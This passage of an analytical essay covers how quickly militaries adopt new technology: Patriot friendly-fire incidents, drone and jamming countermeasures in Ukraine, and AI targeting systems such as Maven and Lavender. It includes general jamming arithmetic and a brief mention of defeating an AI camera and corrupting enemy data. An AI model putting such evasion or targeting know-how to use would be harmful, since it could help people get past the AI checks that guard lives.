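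The Patriot is an American system of radar, computers and missiles that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system from the late 1970s, asked an engineer where the automatic mode came from. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the contractor had adapted it from Safeguard, a system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Anything Safeguard detected at that height was almost certainly hostile, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot mattered little. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft.

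When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, operators used that mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step, and the Army came out of the war very confident in it. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that crews would trust the automation too much, but the Army did not act on the warning. The Army later cut training and assigned less experienced operators.

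On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and so as a threat to the battery. The battery's crew had permission to fire in self-defence and less than ten seconds to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

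Commanders then wanted a second look before any shot, so they put the launchers on standby, where they could not fire until someone made them ready. The batteries stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the crews should prepare. But because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor was a new type that finds its target with its own radar in the last seconds. With no ballistic missile to find, it locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley's earlier study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), describes the F/A-18 itself as misclassified, but his later account fits the sequence of orders better. The Army's investigators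 recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought that unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

In a third incident an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found three weaknesses in the Patriot system. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Radars, aircraft and batteries shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The software and procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 friendly flights.

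This last point explains how a rare error can do so much damage. American batteries made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft:

friendly share of engagements = 2 ÷ (9 + 2) = 18 per cent

Two errors in 41,000 flights is a rate of about one in 20,000, which sounds excellent. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had intercepted them all with the same two errors, friendly aircraft would have made up 2 of 902 engagements, or 0.2 per cent, and the same equipment would have seemed highly successful. Patriot also worked against the missiles it did face. The Board counted eight of the nine interceptions as certain and the ninth as probable, and no missile killed anyone in the defended areas.

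Crews could have caught more of the errors if they had been taught to expect them. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes confused one kind of target with another, but the Army neither fully corrected the fault nor covered it in training. Hawley's team found a culture of "trusting the system without question", and the Army's investigators criticised training that consisted of rote drills. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the sky. Hawley considers a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice, but he doubts that training alone could solve the problem, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly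 always right. The same difficulty arises with the AI systems that now propose targets.

The original fault came mainly from a mode designed for another kind of war, too few points at which operators could intervene, and training that lagged behind each upgrade. Haste had little to do with it, since the Army had had the Patriot for 19 years before the invasion and Hawley's warning for 11. Haste mattered more in the repair. The Army added supervision and taught crews to question the computer, but in a 2006 test of new software, errors like those of 2003 were still too common. Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support the software's release on the promise of later fixes.

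### When haste did no harm

| | What was new | Who had to use it | What it had to do | Testing in the conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panther | most of the tank | two battalions, without joint training | lead an attack through deep defences | almost none |
| M16 | the powder | most American infantry in Vietnam | work every day in the tropics | none before issue |
| GBU-28 | the casing | a few expert crews | hit one kind of bunker | the two main risks |
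| Patriot, 2003 | automatic mode in crowded skies | 40 American batteries | pick out nine missiles among 41,000 flights | yes, but the Army did not act on the results |

Using proven parts was not enough to make it safe to rush a weapon into service. The M16 and ball propellant were both established products when the Army combined them. The GBU-28 also combined established products, a howitzer barrel and a laser kit, but its engineers tested the combination. Testing was not enough either, because the Patriot's tests revealed its fault years before the fault killed anyone. The GBU-28 also benefited from having the same small group run the tests, see the results and be able to change the bomb the next day.

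The number of users determined how much harm an undetected fault could do and how hard it was to fix. Two faulty GBU-28s would have been a disappointment, whereas the Army had to modify 135,000 M16s that soldiers were carrying in combat. The GBU-28's narrow task also mattered, because engineers could list in advance nearly everything the bomb would encounter between the aircraft and the bunker. Nobody could do that for a rifle or for a Patriot battery in crowded airspace.

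The GBU-28 is only one case, but other quick successes look similar. Air Power Australia cites the refuelling probes that British engineers fitted to RAF aircraft during the Falklands War of 1982, and the software for a British laser-targeting pod in the Gulf in 1991. Each changed one part of a working aircraft for a small number of trained crews. Small rushed projects that failed probably left few records, so the success rate even for projects like these is unknown.

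## Drones and jamming in Ukraine, 2022–2026

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have routinely made small, quick changes to working equipment, mostly drones. This is the best recent evidence that speed matters in military technology. Speed has mattered most in changing a drone once the enemy has learned to stop it. Being first with a new type of drone has usually given only a short lead.

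### How jamming stops a drone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that carries a camera and an explosive charge. The operator sees the camera's picture through goggles and steers the drone into a single target, such as a truck or a dugout. A typical one costs as little as $350, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*. With an armour-piercing charge, it can destroy a modern tank.

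The drone needs one radio link to receive commands and another to send back video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. Both the operator's signal and the noise weaken with the square of distance, so at the drone

noise ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose an operator with a 1-watt transmitter attacks a truck 10 kilometres away that carries a 10-watt jammer, and the drone can cope with noise up to 100 times as strong as the signal. Halfway there the noise is 10 times as strong, and the drone flies on. At 2.4 kilometres from the truck the ratio reaches 100 and the link fails. There are several ways round this:

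| Drone maker's answer | What happens to the link |
|---|---|
| None | fails 2.4 km from the truck |
| A frequency the jammer does not cover | holds until the enemy adjusts the jammer |
| Ten times as many frequencies, so the jammer must spread its power | fails 0.9 km from the truck |
| An optical fibre instead of radio | holds |
| Last-stage automatic guidance | fails 2.4 km from the truck, but software steers from there |

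These numbers are invented. Real links are often worse, because hills and trees block the operator's signal as the drone descends.

### Move and counter-move

Ukrainian volunteers began fixing explosives to hobby racing drones in 2022. Russian units had copied them by the autumn of 2023, and the Washington Examiner's *How drone warfare developed in Ukraine in 2025* dates the drones' mass introduction to 2024. Both armies put jammers on vehicles and in trenches, and drone makers on both sides moved their radios to frequencies the jammers did not cover. Both sides have repeated this change ever since, so it has no single date or inventor.

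Russia was the first to replace the drone's radio with optical fibre. A spool on the drone unwinds a fibre about as thick as fishing line that carries commands and video, so there is no radio link to jam. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields* dates the first Russian use to the spring of 2024. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024), which relies on Russian sources, the best-known model first went into combat on 13 August 2024 in Russia's Kursk region. Ukrainian troops had crossed the border there a week earlier, and Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, attributes Russia's large-scale use of the drones to that incursion.

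The manufacturer's head admitted that the fibre broke in one or two of every ten launches, and the line can also snag on obstacles or let the enemy trace where it leads. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise* reports that Ukraine's drone command later put the fibre-guided share of Russian FPVs at only 15 to 20 per cent. But Russian crews used some fibre-guided drones to destroy jammers, which let cheaper radio drones through. They also helped Russia retake Kursk, according to The Kyiv Independent, although Russia had North Korean troops there too and was bombing heavily from the air.

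Ukraine was usually the quicker side, but it was slow to adopt fiber-optic drones because Kyiv at first saw no need for them. Army Recognition's *How Fiber-Optic FPV Drones Are Redefining the Ukrainian Battlefield* dates Ukraine's adoption to early 2025. In August 2025, DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* still described the Ukrainians as racing to catch up, though well-known brigades were by then using the drones. By the three-date test, Russia's advantage lasted about six months on the first date and a year on the second. Ukraine's copies differed from the Russian drones in their use of the spool's hollow core, which Wiggins (2026) describes Russian technicians packing with explosives and Ukrainian engineers using for electronics.

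With last-stage guidance, the operator picks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it if the link fails. Ukraine's TFL-1 module works this way. It is hard to say which side used such guidance first. *Maintaining Our Strategic Advantage*, an article in Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), cites a Russian announcement in October 2024 that the army was sending more AI-guided drones to Ukraine, and a company's promise in July 2025 to supply the Ukrainians with 33,000 guidance kits. Those kits would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly four million drones Ukraine made in 2025. The article found no evidence that any country had used an AI weapon without a human in the loop, but once the link to a drone fails, the human who chose the target can no longer call it off.

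### From the front line to the factory

Changes to Ukraine's drones reach the front quickly because drone users deal directly with drone makers. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, describes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* hundreds of firms and volunteer groups working closely with front-line units, some of which do their own research and development. *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, quotes a judgement that a product can go from prototype to the front within weeks.

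The government also lets units choose much of their own equipment:

1. A crew films each strike and uploads the video to Delta, the army's battlefield data system.
2. Brave1, a government body that supports defence start-ups, checks the video.
3. The unit receives points for each confirmed kill or destroyed vehicle.
4. It exchanges the points for drones, jammers and other gear on an internal marketplace.

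A maker whose drones stop working against new jammers loses orders quickly, because buyers don't have to wait for a ministry to rewrite a specification. The drawback is that the drones vary widely. Vernon notes in *Fighting for Survival* that Ukraine's FPVs come from dozens of manufacturers in constantly changing models, and that results can differ nearly tenfold between the best and worst units and drones.

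Ukraine's drone output has grown very fast. According to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, 41 new companies registered in the country's aircraft industry in 2022, 183 in 2024, and another 107 in the first four months of 2025. Drones account for almost all of that growth. Horowitz and his co-authors expect five to six million drones in 2026. A deputy defence minister said in June that the industry could make 20 million a year if allies paid for them. Almost all Ukrainian drones depended on Chinese parts in the first year of the war, but by 2025 the share had fallen to around 38 per cent.

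Fast changes did much less harm here than they did with the M16. A bad batch of FPVs wastes money and sometimes an opportunity, but the crew is several kilometres away and can try another model the next day. The risk is greater with bigger machines. Jamming sent one Ukrainian sea drone off course in 2026, and it exploded in a Romanian port.

### How many casualties drones cause

Ukraine's General Staff says that 46,230 Russian soldiers were killed or too badly wounded to return in September 2026. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, reports that drones accounted for 32,739 of them, or 71 per cent. Other estimates are a little higher. Horowitz and his co-authors give 75 to 85 per cent of front-line casualties, and Zagorodnyuk writes that drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's forces and cause over 80 per cent of enemy casualties.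 Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until 2026, has said that drones make 95 per cent of strikes, but he was counting attacks, many of which hit nobody.

The official figure could be wrong in either direction. Units earn points for kills, which gives them a reason to overclaim, and two crews may film the same man. A drone may finish off a soldier already wounded by a mine or shell. But if the General Staff overestimates total Russian losses, the true share from drones is higher than 71 per cent. Drone crews also depend on the infantry, whose positions force Russian soldiers to cross open ground where drones can find them, so 20 per cent of the force did not achieve 80 per cent of the results alone. Even so, nobody disputes that drones now do most of the killing. Rifles and machine guns account for about 2 per cent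 of casualties, according to ChinaTalk's *Ukraine War Tactical Update*, an interview with the analyst Rob Lee.

### Russia's larger units

Russia copied Ukraine's methods as well as its drones. The analyst Michael Kofman, in Hvylya's *15 Soldiers per Kilometer*, says that Ukraine began 2025 with big advantages in the zone 15 to 25 kilometres deep where drones attack anything that moves. Russia then built its own version of the Ukrainian "line of drones", a belt of drone teams along the front, and caught up partly through numbers. The Russian state directs the effort centrally, which makes it easier to mass-produce one good design. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, larger Russian drones have carried small ones towards Ukrainian supply routes since at least August 2025, and some fibre-guided drones now relay signals for others, which extends their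 range to as much as 60 kilometres. Lee thinks that Russia closed the gap in 2025 but never overtook Ukraine.

Russia lost ground again when it tried to expand its drone forces quickly. According to The Kyiv Independent's analysis, it enlarged Rubicon, its best drone unit, by lowering entry standards, which made the unit less skilled. A new drone branch took crews away from ordinary brigades, leaving them fewer drones for attack and defence. Over four months the branch recruited only 16 per cent of the students it wanted. The figures come from a Ukrainian drone operator, Dmytro Putiata, who has an obvious interest, though Lee also thinks Russia made mistakes in the expansion.

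Russia's early lead in fibre also became expensive. A 50-kilometre spool that used to cost around $300 now costs around $2,500, so a fibre-guided drone built on a $350 FPV has risen in price from about $650 to $2,850. Ukraine buys from many of the same Chinese suppliers but depends much less on fibre.

Ukraine's recovery in 2026 depended on more than faster changes. In February it cut off Russian forces' use of Starlink, the American satellite internet service, for which Russia has no equivalent. Lee called the loss game-changing, and it depended more on a foreign company's network than on anything Ukraine had invented. New drones also contributed. The Hornet, developed by an American firm, costs around $5,000 and hits trucks up to 160 kilometres behind the front. Putiata says the Russians have moved depots that were 60 to 80 kilometres behind the front to 100 kilometres or more.

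Being first with long-range drones gave Russia a longer lead. Russia bought Shahed drones and the technology to make them from Iran in 2022. Ukraine started from nothing that year and took several years to match the scale of Russia's attacks. Ukraine's best counter is now a small interceptor that costs about $2,300 and destroys a drone worth at least $35,000. On 13 and 14 May 2026 Russia launched 1,567 attack drones, and the Ukrainian air force reported stopping 94 per cent of them.

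### What happened to the front line

None of this has moved the front far. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that Russia took 3,604 square kilometres in 2024 and 4,831 in 2025, or 0.6 and 0.8 per cent of Ukraine, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine Has Slowed to a Crawl*. Ukraine's army chief put Russian gains in 2026 at about 1,700 square kilometres by early December, while Russia claims 6,500 (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026, not the 6,500*). If the Ukrainian figure is right, Russia advanced at well under half its 2025 pace.

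Ukraine has won back a little land. In October Russia lost a net 27 square kilometres, its second monthly loss in a row, according to ISW figures in NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026). In November Russia gained a net area of just under 20 square kilometres, according to ISW figures in Smart and Pfarrer's *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (2026). Kostenko (2026), in the Ukrainian outlet DSnews, reports instead that Ukraine regained 88 square kilometres. Differences of this size matter little in a country of about 600,000 square kilometres.

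Russia's casualties for each square kilometre gained have changed more. CSIS put Russian casualties in 2025 at roughly 35,000 a month, or about 87 per square kilometre. In April 2026, by Ukrainian counts, Russia suffered 35,203 casualties and took 141 square kilometres, or about 250 casualties per square kilometre. The two counts use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but method alone does not explain a nearly threefold rise. Drones have helped Ukraine hold its ground with fewer men. They had a clearer effect at sea, where drone boats, together with missiles, drove much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet from its main base at Sevastopol and made it easier for Ukraine to export grain.

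### Revolution or evolution?

Stephen Biddle, whose study of the Gulf War stressed the difference in skill between the two sides, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that the war in Ukraine showed evolution rather than revolution. He wrote that tank losses were heavy but within the range seen in the world wars. Attacks still succeeded against thin, badly prepared defences and failed against deep ones, as they had for a century, and soldiers could still survive by spreading out, using cover and combining arms. CSIS figures in Defence Matters support his argument. Ukraine advanced an average of 7,400 metres a day against weak defences near Kharkiv in September 2022, but only 90 metres a day against minefields and layers of fortifications at Robotyne the next summer.

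Both attacks came before armies used FPVs in mass, but some later fighting also fits Biddle's view. Ukrainian troops moved fast into Kursk in August 2024 because Russia had left the border thinly defended, and in February 2026 they retook 78 square miles in five days.

Zagorodnyuk makes the fullest case that drones have brought a military revolution, which he defines as a change that leaves forces using the old methods uncompetitive. He agrees that armies still need tanks and artillery, but argues that earlier revolutions did not make older weapons useless either. He also rejects the idea that drones are a poor country's substitute for an air force, pointing to the trouble Iran's drones have given American and Gulf forces. He thinks huge numbers of cheap precision weapons change the cost of defence for rich armies too.

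His best evidence is the change in armoured attacks. By September 2026 Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults because drones could reach 20 kilometres from the front. Its infantry tried to slip through in small groups instead. Sceptics see this as a familiar response to heavy fire; German infantry did something similar in 1918. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* doubts that technology alone can produce the victories a revolution would require. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, ask whether drones look dominant because the armies facing them manoeuvre badly.

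Drones have changed how soldiers on both sides must live, move and attack, as Zagorodnyuk argues, but they have not yet given either side a way to break through a well-prepared defence, as Biddle argues. An expert in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Ukraine's improvement partly to better use of drones, but "much more" to combining them with infantry, artillery and other tools, which has reduced casualties and let worn-out brigades recover.

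## Military AI in use, 2023–2026

The last-stage guidance on some of Ukraine's drones is a modest use of AI, and a module for it costs about $300. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. With a $350 drone and the middle of each range, the cost of each arrival falls by more than half:

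without AI: $350 ÷ 0.15 = about $2,330

with AI: $650 ÷ 0.75 = about $870

Even when drones reach the target area, their strikes are still not very precise. The United States uses AI to choose targets for air strikes, where errors are harder to notice than a drone's. Since January 2026 it has also had a policy of adopting AI as fast as it can. Both the targeting and the policy are recent, and much of the evidence is still missing.

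### From an image to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones and satellites collected far more images than its analysts could look at. Google worked on the project until its employees protested, and withdrew in 2018. The data company Palantir took its place and built the Maven Smart System. Going by the account in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a strike goes like this:

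1. The software gathers data from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and documents, and shows it on one map. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which are programs trained to recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
3. An analyst checks the label and accepts or rejects it.
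4. A user selects a target. The software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need.
5. The user chooses one and orders the strike.
6. Drones or satellites show the result on the same screen.

People decide in steps 3, 4 and 5. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that American targeting doctrine also requires three things before a commander approves a strike: positive identification, an estimate of the harm to civilians weighed against the military need, and a legal review. Annett calls this kind of arrangement "human in the loop". With a human "on the loop", the machine acts while a person supervises and can step in, as Patriot crews did in automatic mode.

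Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to classified networks. Analysts can ask such a model questions in ordinary English and have it look for patterns in thousands of detections or suggest courses of action. An official at the agency that handles the Pentagon's satellite images said that computer vision had raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000.

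How often the yellow boxes are right is less clear. In tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Those figures date from 2024, and the models have probably improved, but Kane and Chaudhry found no newer public ones. A wrong label does not have to become a wrong strike, because an analyst checks it. Suppose the software labels 1,000 objects and gets 600 right:

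| What the analysts do | Right labels passed | Wrong labels passed | Wrong share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 84 per cent of labels correctly | 504 | 64 | 11 per cent |
| Approve everything | 600 | 400 | 40 per cent |

Real analysts probably fall somewhere in between. Hurried analysts may trust the software too readily, as the Patriot crews did, so the time they have to check its output matters as much as the model's accuracy.

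### The campaign against Iran

American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. The Americans hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, called the opening of the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

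CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Cooper's comparison, which implies that the Americans managed about half as much in 2003 without any such software. The tenfold figure makes more sense as a measure of how many targets a given staff can process. The 2003 targeting cell had more than 2,000 people, and in exercises in 2023 and 2024 the 18th Airborne Corps matched its performance with about 20. The strikes still depended on having enough aircraft, tankers and guided bombs within reach.

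Some claims about AI's part in the war go further. Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that the attack that killed Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out in that way without AI. He said this within days of the attack and from outside the armed forces. In June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn court statement that a version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had played a part in 2,000 strikes (eWeek, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*). The government was using his statement to defend the power supply of an xAI data centre, so it had a reason to stress the model's importance.

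Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but did not bring strategic success or change how Americans fight. He compares the tally of targets to the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which were a notoriously bad measure of success. Maven shortened the work of finding targets, but planners could not learn from it whether bombing them would make Iran's government give way.

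The campaign is also weak evidence for Hegseth's strategy, because the strategy was only seven weeks old when the bombing started and Maven was in its ninth year. By the three-date test, Central Command had the system by 2024 and was using it effectively by February 2026 at the latest. There is no public evidence that a rival has copied or countered it, so the window is at least nine months long and still open. But Iran could hardly have built an equivalent, just as Iraq could not match American guided bombs in 1991. Scharre (2026), who has written two books on military AI, doubts that the United States will keep a lead in AI and drones like the one it had in stealth and precision weapons, because both are cheap enough for small states to use. He describes the war with Iran as the country's first experience of this.

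### Gaza

Israel also used AI to speed up its targeting during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. A former chief of staff of the Israeli army said that one of its AI systems could generate around 100 targets a day, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year, according to Tech Brew. An investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, described a system called Lavender that marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that a tenth of the names were wrong, which would be about 3,700 people if the estimate held for the whole list. The investigation found that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack.

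The Israeli army disputes this reporting. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts decide who is a militant. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check either account.

Short reviews are likely whenever software produces targets faster than an army adds people to check them. If 20 people are on duty around the clock,

minutes per target = 20 × minutes available ÷ number of targets

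| Pace | Staff time per target |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets a day | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 1.2 minutes |

American intelligence officials have set the last of these paces as a goal for Maven. The time spent on each target has to cover identification, the estimate of civilian harm and legal review. An army can give each target more time by adding staff, but that reduces the labour the software saves.

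### The school at Minab

During the Iran campaign, an American strike hit a school in the town of Minab. Kane and Chaudhry report 156 dead, including 120 children, while Steckler reports more than 175 children and teachers killed. The US military opened a formal investigation, which was still under way when Steckler's study came out in August 2026.

Critics of the campaign claimed that relying too much on AI had led to targeting errors and civilian deaths, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Nothing public so far establishes that reliance on AI was the cause at Minab. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence points to outdated intelligence and unconnected databases, although an AI error would have suited their case for much more testing of military AI. Software that combines databases might help with the second problem, but it would not correct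 an old entry, and a faster process could leave people less time to question one.

### Orders to hurry

The Department of War strategy of January 2026 reaches far beyond targeting. Its main orders on speed were these:

- Buyers must treat the target of putting new AI models into service within 30 days of release as a primary criterion when they choose a model.
- A Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that is not in law, including rules on testing.
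- Seven "pace-setting projects" report monthly on how fast they deploy and update their systems. One is to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". Each project had six months, until 9 July, to give a first demonstration with its intended users.
- Officials review the funding of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI.

Hegseth also asked for measures of how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions, which would come closer to showing effective use.

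A dispute with Anthropic soon showed how long it can take to replace a model. The company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled it a supply-chain risk, and President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he could not simply turn on other models, because fitting one into a classified system takes a lot of work. In May the department raised the number of AI companies approved for its most secret networks from one to eight. In September officials still expected to need until October to move the last classified work off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Updating a model from an approved supplier should be quicker, but 30 days looks ambitious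 for systems that operations depend on.

On 5 June Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. The adoption pillar requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the assurance pillar requires them to test AI systems and make sure they are reliable and controllable. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them. Defence and intelligence officials got 120 days to submit standard test methods. Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but that rule appears only in Hegseth's strategy. Their stronger objection is that the memorandum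 directs no money to assurance and puts no office in charge of it.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Reports of the size of the cut range from about half to three-quarters because they start from different totals. Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times (2025) reported a planned cut from 94 staff to 46, counting military personnel. The office was back to 45 civilians by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

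GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The auditors identified a risk that weapons would reach troops with hidden faults, but reported no case of this. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that a smaller office, set up to oversee responsible use of AI, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

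The July deadline passed without the demonstrations. In mid-August Kane and Chaudhry reported that the department had not commented on the state of the projects. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the department created more than 100,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, in the first five months of 2026. Like the 30-day rule, that figure measures the arrival of AI tools rather than their use.

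### Which delays to remove

Steckler's examples show that Hegseth has good reason to complain about delay. Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical limits, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. The Army spent about a decade trying to make an ageing drone, the Shadow, work alongside Apache helicopters. Pilots found it a burden and some units deployed without it, but the Army kept publishing papers praising the pairing. The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years and had delivered hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Most were a type that cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost under $1,000. A new AI tool can wait 12 to 18 months for permission to run on a government network, and in a mid-2026 survey none of the officials who replied reported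 a wait of less than six months.

Steckler attributes the deaths of hundreds of soldiers and marines in Iraq to the years they waited for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, which troops had urgently requested. He expects a war with China to quickly remove political and bureaucratic obstacles, but not the shortage of batteries, rare earths and older types of chip, many of which come from China. A war also would not give units time to learn to use new equipment. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, but the first did not arrive until August 2024. This is the best argument for starting early, and it supports early training and integration as much as early purchase.

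Rapid development has worked in at least one recent case. SpektreWorks, a small American firm, won a contract in the summer of 2025 to build LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. The drone was in combat against Iran less than a year later. Like the GBU-28, it was a simple weapon built for a known task from a proven design.

Keeping tests can help speed as well as safety, because commanders are more likely to use a system that has passed a test they trust. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update, unsure how it would behave in combat. Replicator's main drone reached units fairly quickly, but earlier testing had not prepared it for the jamming in Ukraine, where it performed poorly. Ukraine has cut its approval time for drones from a year or two to as little as two weeks. One soldier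 told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for a cheap drone whose failures are easy to see, but a wrong label on a targeting map looks exactly like a right one, and users may not discover the mistake until after the strike, if at all.

Kane and Chaudhry, one of whom works for an institute concerned with AI safety, agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed. They propose speeding up the security check, which assesses whether a program could endanger the network it runs on, because a model may already be out of date by the time it is approved. They would keep a separate test of whether the model performs as its maker claims, measured against human analysts and repeated for each new version. This division seems right. The performance test would slow some updates, and a force that is losing a war might reasonably skip it. But the United States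 was not losing a war when it cut DOT&E, and the $300 million a year that Hegseth expected to save is about 0.03 per cent of a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. The missed deadline also suggests that testing rules were not the main cause of the projects' delays, because the Barrier Removal Board could waive most of those rules.

Maven illustrates how far integration can lag behind use. Every US combatant command now uses it, and staff have begun to apply it to logistics and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Yet in 2026 the Army was only starting to build Maven into the education of its command staffs, according to a U.S. Army article.

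### China

Little is publicly known about how fast China's armed forces are adopting AI, although American officials justify their own haste largely by the race with China. Steckler thinks China has invested in exactly the means of spreading technology that the United States lacks. The firmest evidence for this is that Chinese companies make over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones and American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earths. This industrial capacity would help China produce weapons in quantity, but it does not show whether Chinese units can use AI well. NSPM-11 orders American intelligence agencies to give priority to studying foreign AI, including how other countries use it.

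China is also reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data, exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms and attacking the infrastructure that holds the data. Simple tricks can work too, as when American marines in one trial got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. China could therefore end America's temporary advantage without building its own Maven, just as Russia ended the advantage Ukraine had from Excalibur shells by jamming them.

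Hegseth's strategy counts two decades of data from American military and intelligence operations as an advantage. China would find this hard to copy because it has not fought a major war since 1979. But the Army official in charge of preparing such data for AI said in 2024 that it was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. Organizing and labelling it would be slow, and buying newer models within 30 days would not solve the problem.

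## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The three dates let us compare wars and machines that have little else in common. The table lists the first force to field each technology, then the force that led with it from the date of effective use. Where no rival copied or countered the technology in time, the window ends when the fighting does. The table leaves out the four rushed weapons, which are better evidence of the drawbacks of haste than of how long a lead lasts. It adds one case, the British battleship HMS Dreadnought of 1906.

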